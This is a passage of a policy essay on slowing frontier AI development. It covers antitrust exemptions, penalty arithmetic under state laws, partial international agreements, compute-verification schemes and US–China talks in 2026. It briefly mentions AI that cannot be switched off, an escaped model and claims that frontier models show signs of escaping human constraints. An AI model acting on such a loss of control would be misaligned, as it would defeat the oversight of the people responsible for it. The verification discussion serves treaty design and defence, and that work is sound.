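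The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and it limits damages to the actual harm instead of three times the harm. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could cover a shared testing laboratory but not an agreement to pause development. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger.

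Congress could also pass a new antitrust exemption, as it did for cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from warning each other about hackers. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress put the protection into law. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI with two members of the House. It would protect companies that share information about serious risks, such as biological weapons or AI that people can't switch off, or that coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model because of such risks.

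A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would also have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay that made the risks worse. An essay in Just Security calls abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards. The essay is not neutral, because its writers advised the bill's sponsors, but the safeguards are stricter than the word "exemption" suggests.

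The bill would help with some delays that the companies might want. An executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. If several would accept 90 days but none wants to be the only one waiting, they have a collective action problem, and antitrust law discourages them from solving it.

### The September request and the replies

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

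Officials responded coldly. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Congress had been less hostile earlier in the year, when senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

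Even a waiver from officials might not have protected the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and held that officials' tacit approval would have given them no immunity. Only Congress can reliably stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

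Their evidence seems thin, because it consists largely of executives publicly agreeing with an essay, and none of them promised to develop AI at any particular speed. But the complaint also cites the July petition, which Schulman signed because it would help establish common knowledge among the companies. So public statements that make coordination easier can also be used as evidence in court.

### When a penalty is large enough

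Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A statute can also do something that an exemption can't, which is to make racing unprofitable. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *p* the probability that the government detects and punishes the breach, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply if

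*p* × *F* > *G*.

If releasing a model early brings in an extra $20 million and the government catches half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. Each company then does better by complying whatever the others do, so the companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and only 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Even if New York caught every breach, a first fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the developer.

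Whether the fine is enough depends on what the law demands. The act requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Most of them already write frameworks, so they would save little by refusing to publish one, and a small fine may be sufficient. Hiding an incident could save them far more. If news of it would take 0.1% off the value of a trillion-dollar company, hiding it would save shareholders $1 billion. But the company would also risk lawsuits and lost customers if anyone found out, which probably deter it more than the fine does.

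Lawmakers could tie the penalty to revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company at New York's $500 million threshold, that maximum is 15 times the state's maximum first fine. Lawmakers could also block the product, which would remove the gain from breaking the rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get approval before offering two of its models to foreigners, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the order but had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. that day.

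The government could easily see whether Anthropic was obeying, because anyone can check whether a public model is available. Training and internal use are much harder to see, so *p* is lower there. Embedded evaluators would raise it. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei modelled the idea, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. If the penalty *F* is zero, the product of *p* and *F* is zero however much evaluators raise *p*. Karpf's objection is right about companies in a prisoner's dilemma, though in a stag hunt evaluators could be enough by themselves.

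### What the rules coordinate

Most American rules so far coordinate what companies disclose, and hardly any coordinate how fast they go.

| Rule | What it asks of companies | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | none directly |
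| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | publish frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours | none directly |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | none directly |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | voluntarily form safety teams and hire outside auditors | none directly |
| Schiff–Banks bill | nothing | would allow agreed delays |
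| Bill that Anthropic circulated | accept outside evaluation | a court could block a model in an emergency |

Disclosure can still help companies that are willing to slow down if others do, because each learns something about what its rivals are doing. Audits help more, since a published framework shows only what a company intends to do. Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

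The federal accord may produce audits sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The accord is also voluntary. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that, a few days after the signing, Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". But unlike most earlier pledges, the accord has deadlines that outsiders can check.

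Anthropic has asked for stronger laws than these, though not consistently. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that the government should be able to block a model that fails independent tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens those dangers. A government agency would run them, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

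The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October was weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court case may be too slow once a catastrophe is imminent. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would directly limit the pace of AI development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

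Such a law will have a better chance of passing from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a "potentially chilly response" from the White House, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Who pays for the rules

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. A $2 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.004% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, replying to Silicon Valley libertarians who hold this view, wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies. The state laws support that reply, since they exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their main duties.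 But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a dangerous model without reaching that threshold. Amodei's June proposal would cover such a company because it bases the threshold on computing power.

The objection is stronger against an antitrust exemption, because companies allowed to discuss delays could also discuss prices or customers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". A public law that sets the same limit for every large developer avoids this danger, because the companies do not have to agree on anything in private.

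Companies also complain that state rules conflict. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as Reason describes, but the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. So far the main state laws differ without contradicting each other. A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. State limits on pace would be harder to reconcile, because a company trains a model once for the whole country. If one state required a 30-day wait before a model's first use and another required 90, the stricter state would in effect set the wait for the whole country. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to bring in AI regulation indirectly, according to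 404 Media. A federal law is the obvious way to limit pace, but the gain would not justify the loss if it replaced the states' audits and reports with something weaker. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company later admitted was "not precise enough".

The last objection is that strict rules drive AI work abroad. But a country can apply its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, so a company that left the United States to avoid such a rule would have to give up its American customers too. It could still do research abroad without selling the results, but it would need to move many chips, and the US government already controls their export. California's law has been in force for almost a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have their headquarters there, though this is weak evidence because the law requires so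 little of them.

Foreign developers who were never subject to the rules are a bigger problem than American developers who leave. According to Just Security, the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A company that limits a new model to trusted partners for a while achieves little if a rival sells a similar one to the public, because a Chinese developer needs to copy only one of them. If a narrow exemption let the American companies agree to restrict access together, they might win back some of the lead that a slowdown would use up.

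## Agreements that cover some states but not all

American laws and promises do not bind developers in other countries, so slowing AI for more than a few months would probably take an international agreement. Some states would stay out of it even if it benefited them. Economists worked out why by studying pollution treaties.

### Why states stay outside

In 1994 Scott Barrett asked which environmental treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that makes the cut *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Treaty members also count the benefits to each other, so each member of a treaty with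 *k* members cuts *k* units.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A treaty among all ten countries would give each a payoff of 50. But a country that left would get 81.5, because the other nine would still be making large cuts. Countries would keep gaining by leaving until only three members remained. Each of those three gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so none has a reason to leave. In this version of the model, the treaty is limited to three members however many countries there are. Barrett found that larger treaties can last under other assumptions, but mainly when countries gain little from cooperating.

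In 2015, William Nordhaus suggested a remedy he called a "climate club", whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on everything they import from outsiders. In his model, only agreements that did very little were stable without a penalty, but quite small tariffs could hold together a large club that cut emissions a lot.

The penalty for leaving can be small if the club requires only modest cuts. Suppose the ten countries each promise to cut two units. Each then gets a payoff of 18, and a country that left and went back to cutting one unit would get 18.5, so any penalty above 0.5 is enough to keep it in. If each country had to cut four units, the penalty would have to exceed 4.5.

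### How AI differs from pollution

A limit of three members would do much more harm to a climate treaty than to an AI agreement, because few states can build frontier models and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. Members of an AI agreement could also refuse to sell chips to states that stay out, whereas members of a climate treaty can't keep outsiders from benefiting from cleaner air. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips in Taiwan, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore impose a much harsher penalty than a tariff.

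AI is harder in another respect. A country that stays outside a climate treaty adds only its own emissions to the total, but if the danger from AI depends on the most advanced model, one capable outsider can eventually create all of it. That outsider may also end up in the lead, a benefit beyond free riding on the other countries' restraint.

A club in Nordhaus's sense would sell chips to any state that accepted limits and inspections. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but this is not such a club, because China could not get the restrictions lifted by slowing down. China might not want the chips enough to accept a club's terms. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under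 licence, while it tries to build its own. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, chips will be a useful inducement for some time, though a weaker one each year.

### What a partial agreement buys

The time that members can gain depends on their lead over the strongest outsider. Suppose the lead is *L* months when everyone is going at full speed, and the members then slow to a fraction *s* of that speed. Each month the outsiders make a month's progress and the members make only *s*, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *s*. The outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a lead of eight months, the results are:

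| Members' speed | Months until outsiders catch up | Members' progress, in months at full speed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 25% | 10.7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The extra time is *L* for any value of *s*. The members take *L*/(1 − *s*) months to make progress that would have taken *sL*/(1 − *s*) months at full speed, and the difference is *L*. A partial agreement can therefore delay the frontier by at most the length of the lead, after which the frontier advances at the outsiders' speed.

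Members can still choose when to use the eight months of delay. If they stop, they spend all of it studying the models they have now. If they go at half speed, they spread that time over the next stretch of progress and can use some of it to study models that are more dangerous and more informative. Going at half speed is probably better, for the same reason that a single company might save its lead for later.

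To gain more than *L*, the members must either recruit the outsider closest behind or slow the outsiders down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but that if China paused too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. By these figures, recruiting China would roughly quadruple the time gained.

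When the members slow down, outsiders who depend on their work slow down too. Suppose a share *d* of the outsiders' progress comes from reading the members' papers or copying their models, and that this part slows in proportion to the members' own progress. The outsiders' speed is then 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), the gap shrinks by (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) a month, and the extra time rises to *L*/(1 − *d*). If half of the outsiders' progress comes from the members' work, a lead of eight months gives the members sixteen months of extra time.

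Withholding chips works differently, because it can hold outsiders to some fraction *r* of full speed whatever the members do. Outsiders then close a lead of *L* months in *L*/(*r* − *s*) months, where *s* is the members' speed, so the time members gain depends on how fast they go. If *L* = 8 and *r* = 0.75, members who stop completely gain 10.7 months, and members who go at half speed gain 16. Members who go at 75% are never caught, and gain three months every year for as long as the chip controls work. So against outsiders who are short of chips, a moderate slowdown gains more time than a pause.

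Members would gain less time if their slowdown sent researchers and investment abroad and so sped up the outsiders. If outsiders went at 125% of their previous speed, members going at half speed would gain only 5.3 months from the same lead.

It is hard to say which case fits China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Yet on most measures Chinese models are only three to eight months behind. Either copying accounts for much of their progress, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too, or a shortage of chips holds developers back less than the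 policymakers behind the export controls assume. American complaints about distillation are some evidence of copying, but nobody has a good estimate of *d*.

### Checking that members keep their word

A state that slows down needs to know that the other members have done so as well. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

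| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | yes, within political limits | yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | yes | yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | no | maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | no | yes |
| Rules on AI weapons | very limited | limited |

A slowdown belongs in the fourth row, which has the largest gap between now and later. The "yes" in that row depends on somebody making the effort, but it is more robust than it looks because Harack and colleagues made several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

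Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects that few companies make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. A chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

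**Data centres** are harder to hide than chips, though a government breaking a promise not to train large models would spread the work over many small sites. Other countries can use satellite pictures and electricity use to estimate how much a country is building without its permission, but they can't tell what the computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea for data centres is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training across many groups requires moving enormous amounts of data between them, while answering users' questions in text requires very little. Inspectors could let each group of, say, 128 chips keep fast links within the group but only a slow link to everything else. They would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes.

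To check for forbidden **training runs**, inspectors would need each data centre to record what its chips did. They would check part of the record by running some of the work again, and the centre would then have to show that the computing time still unaccounted for was too little for a forbidden run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones a second. A run at the limit takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are too few for a run at the limit, but the 720,000 from two months would be enough. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unaccounted hours over time and across every centre in the country.

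Rerunning the work also requires a computer that both governments trust with their secrets, and none exists yet. An alternative is to put a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to check the chip's work and reveal only the result of the check. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

States might also want to test each other's finished models. They could use secure hardware to verify that the model being tested is the one in use, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Designing a good test of whether a model is dangerous is a separate and largely unsolved problem.

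**Staff** can reveal things that no machine records, such as an improvement in algorithms that takes few chips to develop. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could begin immediately. If a secret project had 200 people and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them would do so that year. For a closed state, 1% is far too high. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about fifteen years after the treaty banning such weapons before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described it to the British.

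Individual checks can be imperfect if there are several independent ones. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them and three on people. A state with an even chance of evading each of three independent checks would evade all three only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues add that much of the technology still has to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it. A government that controls the site, the guards and the staff may be able to defeat several layers at once.

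Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but physical access can often substitute for missing technology. States that wanted an agreement next year could have one if they let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive data centres, though few would do that today.

### Three designs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most ambitious of the main proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through a council that could later admit other states. The treaty, which could last for decades, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Members would track down existing AI chips and move them to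 monitored sites. They would use sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage against states that continued the AI development the treaty forbids.

The upper limit is low. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about five times as much computing as the limit allows. A fixed limit would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If better algorithms tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve each year, a permitted training run in three years would match one 27 times as large today. The draft therefore restricts research as well, but this restriction is the part most likely to fail, because a small team can develop a new algorithm without attracting attention.

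The treaty also depends on both governments coming to fear superintelligence more than each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They list other drawbacks, including the end of the American lead, leaks of secret information during inspections and some risk of authoritarian control. Because nobody would own a superintelligence, the treaty would avoid the worst kind of concentrated power. But two governments would decide what everyone else's scientists could study, and it is unclear who could make them stop once the danger had passed.

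*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes **deterrence by sabotage**, which needs no treaty and so applies even to states that would never sign one. In the lead formula, repeated sabotage lowers *r*.

For this to work, each state must be able to see what its rivals are building, tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary work, and damage the project behind such a bid without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one project in fifty is a real bid, and that spies recognise 90% of real bids but mistake 5% of ordinary projects for real bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be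 false. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly be bombing or hacking data centres doing ordinary work, while one that waited for certainty might act too late to stop a real bid.

Sabotage makes it harder for one country to dominate the rest, provided that at least two can carry it out. Smaller states, which could not use sabotage as a veto, would have to accept the decisions of those that could.

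In the remaining design, a coalition keeps the best chips and models to itself and uses part of the resulting lead time to work on safety. Amodei's January plan for the democracies followed this design. Scher and Thiergart accept that such a coalition could make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term. If export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development with domestic law.

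This design requires the least from rivals and is the closest to present American policy. But under the formula, the coalition gets only *L* extra months, plus whatever it can add by slowing the outsiders. A theft of the leading model's weights could reduce *L* to almost nothing overnight, and Anthropic has admitted that the security needed to stop the most capable states is not currently achievable. The members might also try to keep their lead instead of using it for safety. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

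A successful coalition would hold more power than anyone would under the other two designs, because it would have superintelligence while its rivals had none. The rivals can foresee this, so they have good reason to hurry, steal or attack. The coalition's members would also have to trust whichever government or company led the work. A coalition could reduce both fears by promising outsiders a share of the benefits in advance, but such a promise would be hard to make binding on somebody that powerful.

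The three designs can work together. The draft treaty relies on sabotage against the last holdouts, and a coalition could use its extra months to negotiate with the states it had shut out.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, as Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between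 their armed forces.

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents, but that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

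When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. But Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

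The military pledge is in the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. Both sides might keep it anyway, since neither army wants weapons that start a war by themselves. But once a war had begun, both would know that a side that waited for a human decision could lose to one that didn't.

The incident channel is more modest and probably more useful. A government that can ask its rival directly about an incident is less likely to mistake an escaped model for a weapon. The channel would be valuable under any of the three designs, and it would not slow anyone's AI development.

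China's official language about the danger of AI has become stronger. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and China had dismissed the American companies' September call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. But it would be odd for the party to publish the essay if its leaders thought Americans had invented the danger.

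Even if both governments wanted a slowdown, they would have to agree on how to share the burden. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries halve their speed, the gap stays at eight months' worth of progress, but China needs 16 months to cover it. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as a plan to keep China second. If they instead agree on a ceiling four months of progress beyond the best American model, the United States reaches it in four months and China in twelve, which ends the American lead. Trump and Bessent have both said they want to preserve that lead. A compromise might combine equal speeds with more chips for China under inspection, but Washington would have to reverse the restrictions it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting.
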